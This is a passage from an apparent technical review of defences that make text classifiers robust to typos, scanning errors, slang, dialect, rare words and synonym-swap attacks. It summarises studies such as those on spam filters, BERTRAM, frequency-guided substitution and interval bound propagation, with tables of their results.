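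Náplava and colleagues found that a model's relative performance dropped roughly in line with the share of altered words, and that the drop was similar for writer groups with quite different mixtures of errors. They conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than its type. This need not contradict the results on deleted letters, which concern which noise is useful in training, because the study measured how much noise harms an undefended model. The writer groups also make mostly the same types of error, so their noise differs much less than shuffled words differ from keyboard errors.

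One exception was named-entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text and depends heavily on capitals. Lowercasing the test text cut F1 from 83 or more to about 50 in English and Czech, but only from 83 to 74 in German, where all nouns have capitals.

Náplava and colleagues then compared noisy training with a separate program that corrects spelling and grammar before the model gets the text. Both defences slightly reduced performance on clean text and helped only above a certain noise level, which was at most 5% of words. Carefully written text may fall below that level. In Czech tagging and parsing, the best amount of training noise was close to the amount in the test text, so estimating how noisy the incoming text will be should help in choosing the training noise rate.

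Automatic correction worked better for tagging, parsing and entity recognition, which have little labelled data, while noisy training worked better for translation, which had a large model and millions of training sentences. Noisy training also did better on 2,223 real sentences that users had typed into a translation website, where the model scored 43.3 BLEU without a defence, 44.1 with correction and 47.0 with noisy training. The undefended model scored 50.9 on versions of these sentences that people had corrected by hand, so noisy training recovered about half the loss and automatic correction about a tenth.

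Náplava and colleagues suggest that a model with few labelled examples has trouble learning a task and the noise at the same time. Many text classifiers have few labelled examples, which would favour correcting the text over training on noisy text. However, the study's comparison covers tasks that label individual words. A model that must output the dictionary form of a misspelled word benefits directly from corrected spelling, while a spam filter can often classify a message without it.

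### Several imitations of one scanner

Scanning software makes different mistakes from a typist, such as confusing characters that look alike on paper. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, tried to prepare classifiers for such mistakes without scanned training data. Their classifiers detect metaphor, personification and parallelism in sentences from Chinese schoolchildren's essays. To test them, they had people copy the sentences by hand, photographed the copies and ran them through two commercial scanning programs.

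They produced training noise in three ways. The first draws replacements from a table of the scanner's typical confusions. The second uses the same table but alters the words that matter most to the classifier. The third uses a neural network trained on 40,000 pairs of correct and scanned texts to turn correct text into scanned text, which can also imitate errors that span several characters. The results table gives BERT's F1 score on texts from the scanner that made more mistakes.

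| Training | Metaphor | Personification | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 0.838 | 0.777 | 0.659 |
| With confusion table | 0.852 | 0.806 | 0.723 |
| With attack on important words | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.727 |
| With neural network | 0.852 | 0.790 | 0.734 |
| With all three merged | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.719 |
| With all three, selected and weighted | 0.871 | 0.817 | 0.753 |

Merging all three sources didn't beat the best single source on any task. With the other scanner, merging clearly beat the best single source only for personification. A likely reason is that the three sources imitate the same scanner, so merging them adds more copies but few new kinds of error.

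The last row uses a selection step similar to adversarial training. In every pass over the data, Xu and colleagues compare the model's internal representation of each clean text with that of its noisy copies. They keep the copies whose representations are furthest from the original and train on these plus all the clean texts. The loss is

L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · L_distance,

where L_task is the usual classification loss and L_distance grows as the model's outputs on the clean text and its noisy copy diverge. The selection therefore favours copies that the model still treats differently, whether or not it labels them wrongly.

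Xu and colleagues also tested transfer by training one classifier on the output of TextFooler, a word-replacement attack that does not imitate scanning errors. Its F1 was higher than that of the classifier trained on clean text in five of the six tests on scanned texts. This evidence is weak, because each task has only 48 to 156 positive examples and F1 on clean text also rose for two of the three tasks. The two kinds of noise may also be more alike than they seem, because Chinese BERT reads text character by character, so a scanning error usually replaces one familiar token with another, as a word-replacement attack does.

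### Spam filters and attacks left out of training

The September 2026 spam study by Salman and colleagues, the source of the earlier example grid, is the most recent and best-planned test of transfer in classification. They trained a filter on two attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters, and left out seven others. They put five of the seven in the same class as inserted letters because these change visible characters or words. The other two, look-alike letters from another script and reversed display order, change how the text is encoded.

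They measure transfer by the generalisation gap, which is the detection rate of a filter trained on all nine attacks minus that of the filter trained on two. The table adds the same gap for the undefended filter, calculated from their figures.

| Attack left out of training | Gap, undefended (points) | Gap, trained on two attacks (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced by a similar one | 1.7 | −0.3 | 1.18 |
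| Letter replaced by a similar symbol | 2.8 | −0.3 | 1.11 |
| Letter deleted | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| Letters swapped | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| Space inserted | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| Display order reversed | 11.7 | 4.0 | 0.66 |
| Look-alike letters | 58.2 | 19.8 | 0.66 |

The gap is at most 2.3 points for the five same-class attacks, which Salman and colleagues describe as almost perfect transfer. But the undefended filter already had gaps of less than 5 points on these attacks, so the defence had little room to narrow them.

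For the two encoding-level attacks, they call the transfer weaker and uneven, with gaps of 4.0 and 19.8 points. But training closed two thirds of the gap in both cases, a larger share than for inserted spaces. This may be partly because one of the two training attacks, invisible characters, is also an encoding trick. The boundary between the classes of attack is therefore less sharp than the gaps in points suggest.

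The filter trained on all nine attacks caught 94.6% of messages with invisible characters, about as many as the undefended filter, while the one trained on two attacks caught 98.7%. As in the translation grid, broad training did worse than narrow training on the noise the narrow model was trained on.

A more fragile filter would have made a better test. An openly available spam filter that Salman and colleagues downloaded dropped from 96.4% to 51.0% when spaces were inserted into the text. Repeating the experiment with that filter would show whether same-class transfer occurs when there is a lot of lost performance to recover.

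### Letting several filters vote

Training on two attacks left a gap, so Salman and colleagues combined filters that split text differently, since an alteration that fools one tokenizer may not fool another. Their best combination marks a message as spam if any of three filters does: the BERT trained on two attacks, a recurrent network that takes whole words as input, or fastText, which uses fragments of words.

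The table shows the downside of this. Its last column, calculated from their error rates, gives the share of flagged messages that would be spam if 5% of all messages were spam.

| Filter | Look-alike letters caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Flagged messages that are spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 41.3% | 0.30% | 95% |
| Three undefended filters, any vote | 83.4% | 2.86% | 65% |
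| Same three, BERT trained on two attacks | 88.6% | 2.94% | 64% |
| Seven undefended filters, any vote | 85.0% | 11.36% | 32% |

The combination that includes the trained BERT catches 8.9 percentage points more look-alike messages than that BERT does alone. If the three filters made independent mistakes, they would together miss only about 4% of these messages, but they miss 11%, so they tend to miss the same messages. The recurrent network probably causes most of the false alarms, because it flags 2.90% of legitimate messages by itself.

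For bank messages and one-time passwords, where a blocked message does real harm, Salman and colleagues recommend blocking only when most or all of the filters flag a message, or when any one does if there are only three filters. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but removes most of the defence's benefit. A majority vote among the three filters that include the trained BERT catches only 48.6% of look-alike messages, far fewer than the trained BERT catches alone. A single trained BERT may be the better choice for these channels.

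### Does transfer stop at the edge of a family?

These studies seem to suggest that defences transfer within a family of shifts but not between families. The table tests this rule with recovered shares calculated from the published scores, counting all letter edits as one family.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Same family? | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk, French | All letters shuffled | One swap per word | Yes | 0.90 |
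| | One swap per word | All letters shuffled | Yes | 0.02 |
| | All letters shuffled | Neighbouring key | Yes | −0.15 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues, German | Four letter edits | Human misspellings | Yes | 0.50 |
| Náplava and colleagues | Imitated human errors | Real user sentences | Yes | 0.49 |
| Salman and colleagues | Inserted letters, invisible characters | Letters swapped | Yes | 1.06 |
| | Same | Display order reversed | Partly | 0.62 |
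| Xu and colleagues, six tests | Words replaced | Scanning errors | No | −0.06 to 0.87 |

The similarity of two kinds of noise only loosely predicts whether robustness transfers between them. Transfer can fail completely between two kinds of letter edit, yet something like transfer occurs between word replacements and scanning errors. The 2026 tokenization study by Tao and colleagues also had mixed results. Noisy sentence pairs helped its embedding models only against character noise, while its language models gained about as much from word noise as from character noise.

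A better predictor seems to be whether the training noise forces the model to ignore whatever the test noise changes. Shuffling removes the information in letter order, so it protects against swaps, but the model still relies fully on having the right letters. Deletions and insertions change both the letters and the distances between them, as many human errors do. None of these edits helps with Reddit slang, because changing letters can't teach the model what an unknown word means.

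These shares were also measured on random noise or fixed sets of altered texts. In the study by Pruthi and colleagues, adversarial training recovered only 3% of the accuracy BERT lost when an attacker could search for the worst single edit.

### Broad mixtures of transformations

If protection depends on what the training noise covers, a developer might train on as many transformations as possible. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) collects 41 of them, from typos and synonyms to emojis and whole new sentences. It also includes transformations that change the label in a known way, such as replacing "love" with "hate" in "I love pizza", which turns a positive example into a negative one. Others join texts from two classes and give the result a mixed label, such as half "surfing" and half "machine learning". An adaptive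 version mixes the classes the model currently confuses most.

They trained BERT on six topic and sentiment datasets with 10, 200 or 2,500 examples per class, and expanded each training set thirtyfold. The table gives the average accuracy on the ordinary test sets.

| Training data | 10 per class | 200 per class | 2,500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 72.3% | 87.5% | 89.9% |
| Best label-preserving method | 79.5% | 87.7% | 89.9% |
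| Best label-changing method | 79.8% | 88.2% | 90.5% |
| Random mixture of both kinds | 78.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |

Almost any augmentation helps with 10 examples per class, but with 2,500 the random mixture was less accurate than no augmentation on all six datasets. The rows marked "best" overstate accuracy because Harel-Canada and colleagues picked the winner on each dataset by its test score, from two label-preserving methods but seven label-changing ones.

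These accuracies are for unaltered text. Harel-Canada and colleagues also attacked the trained models, and report that 11 of the 12 configurations that were more robust than the undefended baseline involved label-changing transformations. But eight of their ten augmentation methods include such transformations, so nine or ten of the 12 successes would involve them even if all ten methods were equally likely to help. The count also leaves out how often label-changing methods failed to improve robustness, which a developer would need to know before relying on one.

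## Defences for unusual vocabulary

Training on noisy text does not teach a classifier what an unfamiliar word means. Correctly spelled words can be unfamiliar for several reasons, and a defence that helps with one kind of word can do harm with another. For example, a spelling corrector that fixes typos can also change rare names.

### Four kinds of unusual word

| Kind of word | Example | Why the classifier errs |
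|---|---|---|
| Rare but standard | "odoriferous" in a film review | The model has met the word too seldom to represent it well |
| Technical term or name | "metronidazole", an antibiotic, in a question to a pharmacist | The labelled data contain too few examples to link the word to a label, or link it to the wrong one |
| Slang or dialect | "smack" for heroin | The model represents the word well, but with another meaning |
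| Newly coined | A drug name that dealers invented last month | The model has only the spelling and the surrounding words |

The causes can overlap, since a small model may represent "metronidazole" poorly and also lack a link between the word and the label. The distinction is still useful because more text containing a word can improve its representation, but the model needs labelled examples or some other source of knowledge to link the word to the label.

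Slang often reuses ordinary words. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads on Reddit, says language models have trouble detecting it partly because they must infer the meaning from context. A dialect can also have its own grammar and set phrases. In Indian English, "prepone" means to bring forward and "do the needful" means to do what is required. Misreading a dialect can have serious consequences. Michel mentions a translation system that turned a dialect form of "good morning" into "attack them".

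### Replacing rare words with common ones

One defence rewrites the classifier's input to use words that are common in its training data. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) builds on the observation that attacks based on synonyms usually put in rarer words. The attack PWWS, for example, picks its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. On SST-2's film reviews, it typically replaced words that occur about 120 times in the training data with words that occur about 18 times.

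The defence reverses this tendency:

1. Let φ(w) be the natural logarithm of the number of times that word w occurs in the training data.
2. Select every word in the input for which φ(w) is below a threshold δ.
3. For each selected word, collect its synonyms in WordNet and its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a public set of word vectors.
4. Replace the word with the most frequent of these candidates, if that candidate is more frequent than the word itself.

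Mozes and colleagues also use the rewritten text to detect attacks. If X is the original text, X′ the rewritten one and y the label predicted for X, they flag X as altered when the probability of y falls by more than a threshold γ:

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

Suppose a pharmacy uses a classifier to find questions that need a warning about alcohol, and a customer asks, "Can I imbibe wine while taking metronidazole?" The correct label is "warn", because the usual advice is not to drink with this antibiotic. Let δ be 3.0, which corresponds to 20 occurrences.

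| Word | Occurrences | φ | Candidates, with occurrences | Word after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imbibe | 3 | 1.1 | drink (900), absorb (40) | drink |
| wine | 150 | 5.0 | not needed | wine |
| metronidazole | 12 | 2.5 | amoxicillin (310), doxycycline (45) | amoxicillin |

The classifier now receives "Can I drink wine while taking amoxicillin?" Replacing "imbibe" helps, because the training data contain many questions about drinking. Replacing "metronidazole" removes the word that determined the label, because amoxicillin carries no such warning about alcohol. If the probability of "warn" falls from 0.90 to 0.10, the detector will also flag a genuine question as an attack. A threshold of 2.3 would have kept "metronidazole" here, but only because of the counts in this example, since a word's frequency does not show whether the label depends on it.

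Film reviews contain few such terms, so they are a favourable test. Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, and compared their rule with DISP, the detector and estimator by Zhou and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The recovered shares are calculated from RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered reviews (94.9% on SST-2 and 93.4% on IMDb).

| Reviews and attack | Undefended | DISP | Frequency rule | Recovered share, DISP | Recovered share, frequency rule |
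|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, random synonyms | 87.2 | 86.6 | 90.0 | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| SST-2, genetic search | 40.8 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 41.0 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| IMDb, genetic search | 47.7 | 74.1 | 80.6 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

In one case, PWWS replaced "smart" and "sweet" with "impertinent" and "odoriferous" in the review "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa classified the result as negative. The rule restored both original words, which it could do because the attack and the defence both take synonyms from WordNet. An attacker with a different source of synonyms might do better, although the results for the genetic search, which works differently, do not show a consistent weakness in the defence.

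On older networks, Mozes and colleagues also tested a cruder method that replaces each out-of-vocabulary word with a random related word from the training vocabulary. The frequency rule worked much better. Against the genetic search on IMDb, one network scored 10.7% undefended, 21.3% with random replacement and 68.5% with the frequency rule. An attacker could avoid the rule by using only equally common synonyms. In a preliminary test, this restriction left the attacks with fewer candidate words and weakened them considerably.

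The rule lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered reviews by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2. Mozes and colleagues state that it covers only word-level attacks, whereas DISP also handles letter edits. A misspelling such as "beuatiful" is rare enough for the rule to select, but WordNet has no entry for it, so the rule will often find no replacement. Both datasets contain film reviews, so the experiments don't test the rule in a new domain, where more of the rare words are likely to matter.

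### Building a better vector for a rare word

Instead of removing a rare word, a developer can improve the model's representation of it. Schick and Schütze (2019), in *BERTRAM*, do this for BERT, which would otherwise receive a word such as "washables" as a series of fragments. Their method builds one vector for the whole word:

1. Average the learned vectors of the word's letter sequences. This gives a vector based on spelling alone.
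2. Find a sentence that contains the word, such as one that mentions "other washables such as trousers", and blank the word out.
3. Put the spelling vector and a colon in front of the sentence, in imitation of a dictionary entry, and run BERT on the result. BERT's output at the blank gives a vector vᵢ that combines spelling and context.
4. Repeat this for other sentences that contain the word and take a weighted sum, v = Σ ρᵢvᵢ. A small trained layer sets the weights ρᵢ, so that informative sentences count for more.

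The method is trained on frequent words, for which BERT already has good vectors. For each such word w, it builds a vector v from the word's spelling and context, and training minimises ‖e_w − v‖², where e_w is BERT's vector for w. BERT's parameters stay fixed. The trained method can then build good vectors for rare words in the same way.

Schick and Schütze first tested the new vectors on sentences such as "A lingonberry is a ___". For words that occur fewer than ten times in their Wikipedia text, they measured the mean of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the first acceptable answer in the model's list. The vectors raised this mean from 0.112 to 0.269 for BERT, but only from 0.270 to 0.306 for the large version of RoBERTa.

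Ordinary classification test sets seldom contain texts whose label depends on rare words, so they made their own. They took texts that BERT classified correctly and blanked out the most important words, up to five, until the label changed. Then they filled each blank with a rare synonym or a misspelling of the original word. A model should classify the new text correctly if it understands the new words, but will probably fail if it ignores them. Since BERT classified all the original texts correctly, accuracy before replacement was 100%, and the recovered shares below are relative to that.

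The three datasets are MNLI, an inference task; AG News, where a model must identify the topic of a news story; and DBPedia, where it must identify what a text describes, such as a company or an artist. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Texts with at least one | BERT | With BERTRAM | With BERTRAM and unlabelled test texts | Recovered share, BERTRAM | Recovered share, with test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
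| MNLI | misspelling | 49.1 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| | rare synonym | 53.4 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| AG News | misspelling | 54.8 | 63.3 | 62.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | rare synonym | 61.9 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| DBPedia | misspelling | 46.0 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| | rare synonym | 57.6 | 67.2 | 76.7 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The method helps with misspellings about as much as with rare synonyms, although its training did not target misspellings. This is one of the clearer cases of transfer between families of shifts, but the shares are mostly small. Some texts may also contain both a misspelling and a rare synonym, so the two kinds of text overlap. No attacker searched for the spellings most likely to fool the classifier.

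For the column with unlabelled test texts, Schick and Schütze gave the method extra sentences from the test set without their labels, as a developer could do with incoming messages. This added at most three sentences for over 90% of the rare words and required no retraining, yet it usually helped. A newly coined drug name could therefore get a usable vector after a few appearances. The method would not help with "smack", because it does not create new vectors for frequent words, which already have them.

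The gains were smaller for RoBERTa. In a further test on MNLI, they disappeared for words that occur more than about 500 times in the reference text. Current models are pretrained on far more text than BERT or RoBERTa, so they probably represent fewer words poorly.

### Tying slang to standard forms

A text normaliser can use spelling to find the standard form of some slang, such as "pls", but not of words like "banger". For those, it needs a dictionary, which becomes outdated, or a model that has already learned them.

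Bhalerao and colleagues developed a related method that links the vectors of similarly spelled words and leaves the text unchanged. They describe each word by its spelling similarity to about 385 reference words, then train a small network that also uses the nearby words. For two different words, the similarity is the length of the shorter word divided by the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one into the other.

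This links "likee" to "like", with a similarity of 4/1 = 4. But "lime" and "like" have the same similarity, and "banger" has a similarity of 6 to "banker" and only 0.5 to "hit". Training the network on context can correct some of these misleading similarities, though apparently not all. For 100 dictionary words, spelling distance and vector distance had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.05 for FastText. Bhalerao and colleagues treat the high correlation as a strength. It helps with misspellings but is a weakness for correct, unusual words, because their vectors partly reflect the meanings of words that look similar.

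In their test on engagement bait, the AUC of their full system fell only from 0.70 to 0.67 when they altered the posts. However, FastText with just their two clean-up rules scored above 0.67 on altered posts, so the special vectors seem to add little beyond the rules. None of their ten types of alteration replaces a standard word with slang.

### Slang and current language models

Large language models offer another approach because they can infer a word's meaning from context. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) reports a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4, without training for the task, detected slang about as well as BERT-like models fine-tuned for it.

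*Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell if tweets referred to opioids. Each model reasoned about the tweets before giving a one-word answer for each. The word "fenty" can mean the opioid fentanyl or a brand of make-up, and only 6.7% of the 492 tweets that contained it were about opioids. The models' F1 scores on these tweets ranged from 0.824 to 0.972, while the best of six published lists of drug terms scored 0.126. A filter that marks every "fenty" tweet as opioid-related would also score 0.126, so the lists are a weak baseline. The models did worse on "smack", with F1 scores from 0.540 to 0.862.

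To imitate new slang, they then took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 others, and replaced the ambiguous word in each with the name of a Pokémon, a creature from a video game. On average the models had a precision of 0.981 and a recall of 0.587, which means they found about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets with about one false alarm. The context was therefore enough in many tweets but not in all, which is understandable in such short texts. Because the models had already learned a meaning for Pokémon names, the test is closer to reusing an existing word than to coining a new one.

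The correct labels are uncertain. Two people independently labelled 2,000 tweets, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Cost also limits this approach. *From Utterances to Networks* had to process about 100 million Reddit posts, so it tested only small open models and added a separate step to clean up the model's output and improve precision. A spam or toxicity filter may face similar volumes. These slang tests don't vary spelling or topic in a controlled way, so they don't show how the same models would handle several shifts at once.

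### How much dialect costs a classifier

Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *BESSTIE*, collected Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and Britain, and hired speakers of each variety of English to label them for sentiment and sarcasm. They fine-tuned nine models, from BERT to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, separately on each variety. The table gives the models' average F1 when trained and tested on the same variety.

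| Task | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Indian English has the lowest score in every row, but dialect may not explain the whole gap. The Indian Reddit comments are about half as long as the Australian ones, and only 13% of them are sarcastic, compared with 42% of the Australian ones. Among examples that the Mistral model misclassified, Srirag and colleagues counted 97 dialect features in 90 Indian examples and 9 in 70 Australian ones. They did not report the same count for correctly classified examples, so it is unclear whether dialect features make errors more likely.

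Their transfer results differed between the two tasks. A Mistral model tuned on one variety's sentiment labels did about as well on the other varieties. Tuning it for sarcasm on one variety improved results there but lowered them elsewhere. This is plausible because sarcasm depends more on local references, and it means that labelled data from one dialect can make a classifier worse on another.

A dialect gap in a toxicity filter can lead a site to remove harmless comments. A survey by one of BESSTIE's developers and colleagues found that language models are more likely to label a text as hateful if it is in African American English, according to an article published by ADM+S, an Australian research centre.

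### Dialect data, adapters and further pretraining

Collecting labelled text in every dialect is expensive, so several defences generate it automatically. Multi-VALUE, a software library, applies grammatical rules from a catalogue of English dialects to standard sentences and keeps the original labels. Srirag and colleagues object that the result does not accurately represent real dialect, which also differs in vocabulary, spelling and cultural references. The rules can therefore prepare a classifier for unfamiliar grammar, but probably not for slang.

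A developer can use pairs of standard and rewritten sentences to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters inserted into a model whose other parameters stay fixed. For example, the developer can train the adapter to bring the model's representation of the rewritten sentence close to that of the original. The adapter takes little compute to train, and the developer can remove it for standard text. TADA uses adapters of this general kind to make models robust to dialect input, and DADA (2023), by Liu, Held and Yang, combines components for individual linguistic rules.

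Further pretraining needs no labels or rules. The developer continues the model's original training, usually to predict the next word or a missing one, on a large body of text from the new dialect or field, then fine-tunes the model on the labelled task. The further pretraining can teach the model what words mean in that text and which words occur together, but not how they relate to the classifier's labels.

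In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of three current open models on about 20 million tokens of spoken and written English from 18 countries and regions, then gave them ordinary instruction training. They tested the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on VALUE, the same tasks with sentences rewritten to imitate African American English. The table gives scores in per cent, and the recovered share is relative to the drop in score from GLUE to VALUE before the extra training.

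| Model | GLUE before | VALUE before | GLUE after | VALUE after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 43.7 | −0.91 |

The gap between GLUE and VALUE scores narrowed for all three models, but only Qwen gained much on dialect text. Gemma's gap narrowed because its GLUE score fell more than its VALUE score. Qwen's gain may not come from the further pretraining on dialect text, since its VALUE score was only 50.3 after that pretraining alone, and the published scores include no model that received the instruction training without it.

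Results on real dialect text were similarly mixed. On BESSTIE's sentiment task, Qwen's score rose from 86.1 to 90.2, while Llama's fell from 87.1 to 84.7 and Gemma's from 85.2 to 82.5.

All three models lost between 6 and 12 points on GLUE after further pretraining, and instruction training recovered only part of the loss. Michel describes the general problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier knowledge while training on a new domain. But Painter and colleagues cite work on Québec French in which further pretraining narrowed the dialect gap with little loss on standard benchmarks. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) also found that training on dialect data substantially improved robustness, although it measured translation, not classification.

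Painter and colleagues' other experiment can serve as a test of transfer between dialects. They replaced ordinary instruction training with training on examples that Multi-VALUE had rewritten into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. On VALUE, which imitates a dialect not used in this last stage of training, Llama gained 2 to 5 points over the original model with each of the three versions, Gemma lost 2 to 4, and Qwen's results ranged from a loss of 3 to a gain of 2. So training on one dialect's grammar does not reliably help with another's. Their benchmarks do not include misspellings or synonym swaps.

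### Masking names and technical terms

For some tasks, names and technical terms should not affect the label. A report of a randomised trial should get the same label whether the trial concerns eye surgery or kidney disease. The classifier in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, the May 2026 study discussed earlier, assigns medical articles to 61 types, such as randomised trial, cohort study or case report, using the title, abstract and other details. The researchers kept 33,205 of their 166,192 articles for testing.

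The first step was to examine which words most affected the existing classifier's output. One example of a wrong link between technical terms and labels was an article comparing two anaesthetics in cataract surgery. Its abstract contained the words "prospective randomized study", but the classifier gave the label for randomised trials a probability of only 0.452, below the cut-off, because it put much of the weight on topical words instead of "randomized" and "prospective".

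To measure the problem, the researchers used a medical thesaurus to find names of drugs, diseases, body parts, genes, places and bodily processes. They replaced each with a different term of the same kind, then deleted, inserted or swapped some words at random. In their example, "colorectal cancer" became "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV", while the study type stayed the same.

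They tried two defences, separately and together. In entity masking, they replaced the terms in half of the training texts with markers that give only their type, such as "chemical" or "disorder", so the classifier had to rely on the other words in those texts.

The other defence is domain-adversarial training. Despite its name, it uses no altered texts. The researchers added a second classifier that predicts an article's topic from the main model's internal representation, with 53 topic labels such as "Animals" and "Cardiovascular Diseases". Training improves the topic classifier as usual, but reverses its error signal before passing it on to the main model. The main model therefore learns representations from which the topic is hard to predict. A factor λ controls the strength of this signal and grows with the completed fraction p of training:

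λ(p) = 0.5 · (2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1)

It starts at 0 so that the model can begin learning the task undisturbed, and reaches nearly half its maximum after a tenth of training.

The table gives F1 over all predictions, and the recovered shares are calculated from these scores. The last column is the share of correct predictions that became wrong after the replacement.

| Training | F1, original articles | F1, altered articles | Recovered share | Correct predictions lost |
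|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier | 0.668 | 0.573 | – | 25.4% |
| Entity masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 0.29 | 20.6% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.671 | 0.576 | 0.03 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 0.33 | 19.9% |

Masking accounts for almost all the gain on altered articles. Domain-adversarial training slightly improved the score on original articles and made the classifier's probabilities more reliable, but helped little when terms were replaced. The researchers describe the two methods as complementary, but there is little evidence that combining them improves robustness. Adding domain-adversarial training to masking raised F1 on altered articles by only 0.003, and the confidence intervals overlap.

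The test favours masking, because the researchers used the same thesaurus and the same six groups of terms to choose what to mask in training and what to replace in testing. They also ran milder tests that replaced terms with synonyms. With 30% of the terms replaced, the methods differed little, but with 50% or more, the classifiers trained with masking lost less F1 than the one trained without it. This is some evidence that masking helps against synonym swaps, though only for medical terms. The researchers did not test misspellings or articles from a field that was new to the classifiers.

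Masking terms in every training text instead of half of them lowered F1 to 0.661 on original articles and 0.591 on altered ones. Some of the terms carry information about the label, as "metronidazole" did in the pharmacy example. One article described a randomised trial in pigs, which belongs under veterinary trials. The existing classifier labelled it correctly with a probability of 0.559. After masking and domain-adversarial training, the probability fell to 0.495 and the classifier missed the label, because the training had reduced the weight of words about animals.

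## Defences against synonym swaps

The defences described so far have little to act on when an attacker replaces one ordinary word with another. Most research on this shift therefore aims to make the classifier itself insensitive to swaps. Some methods also produce a certificate, a proof that no permitted combination of swaps can change the prediction.

### Why not check every variant

The most direct way to prove that no permitted synonym swap changes a classifier's prediction is to run it on every version of the text. If ten words in a review have five synonyms each, each of those words has six options, counting the original, so there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 versions. A classifier that handles 1,000 versions a second would need almost 17 hours for this one review.

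Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace each word with any of up to eight near neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart. Under these rules, the median IMDb film review has 10³¹ variants, and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹.

They also considered giving all neighbouring words the same vector, much as robust encodings give similar spellings the same code. This fails because each word would share a vector with its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on, which puts 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words in one group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

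### Upper and lower limits

Interval bound propagation avoids listing every sentence that synonym swaps can produce. For example, an invented classifier might add up one number per word and output "positive" if the sum is above zero. In the table below, the second column gives each word's contribution, and the third gives the lowest and highest contributions among the word and its synonyms.

| Word | Contribution | Range over permitted synonyms |
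|---|---|---|
| beautiful | 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| relentless | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| darkness | −0.6 | −1.0 to −0.4 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 0.7 to 2.5 |

The lowest possible sum is 1.2 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.7. This is above zero, so no combination of these synonyms can make the label negative. With five synonyms per word, this check requires computing 18 contributions instead of classifying 216 sentences.

A neural network mixes the words in several layers, so the method carries the limits through each layer in turn:

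1. For each word, look up the vectors of the word and its permitted substitutes. In every coordinate, keep the smallest and the largest value.
2. At a layer that computes a weighted sum, find the lower limit by pairing positive weights with lower limits and negative weights with upper limits. If p lies between 1 and 2 and q between 0 and 1, then 2p − 3q lies between −1 and 4.
3. At an activation function that never decreases, apply the function to both limits.
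4. Where the network multiplies two values, compute the four products of their limits and keep the smallest and the largest.
5. At the end, compare the lower limit of the correct label's logit with the upper limits of the others. If it is higher, the prediction has a certificate.

The limits always contain the true values but can be far too wide, because each step treats values as independent even when they depend on the same word. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of IMDb reviews for an ordinarily trained convolutional network, which applies filters to short runs of words.

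They therefore trained the network to have narrow limits. If ℓ is the usual loss and u the highest loss that the limits allow, training minimises

(1 − κ) · ℓ + κ · u,

where κ sets the weight of the worst case. The permitted ranges start small and grow during training. A learned layer also reshapes the word vectors so that synonyms fit into a tighter box. Without that layer, certified accuracy never rose above 52.2% on the development reviews.

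### What the bounds cost and restore

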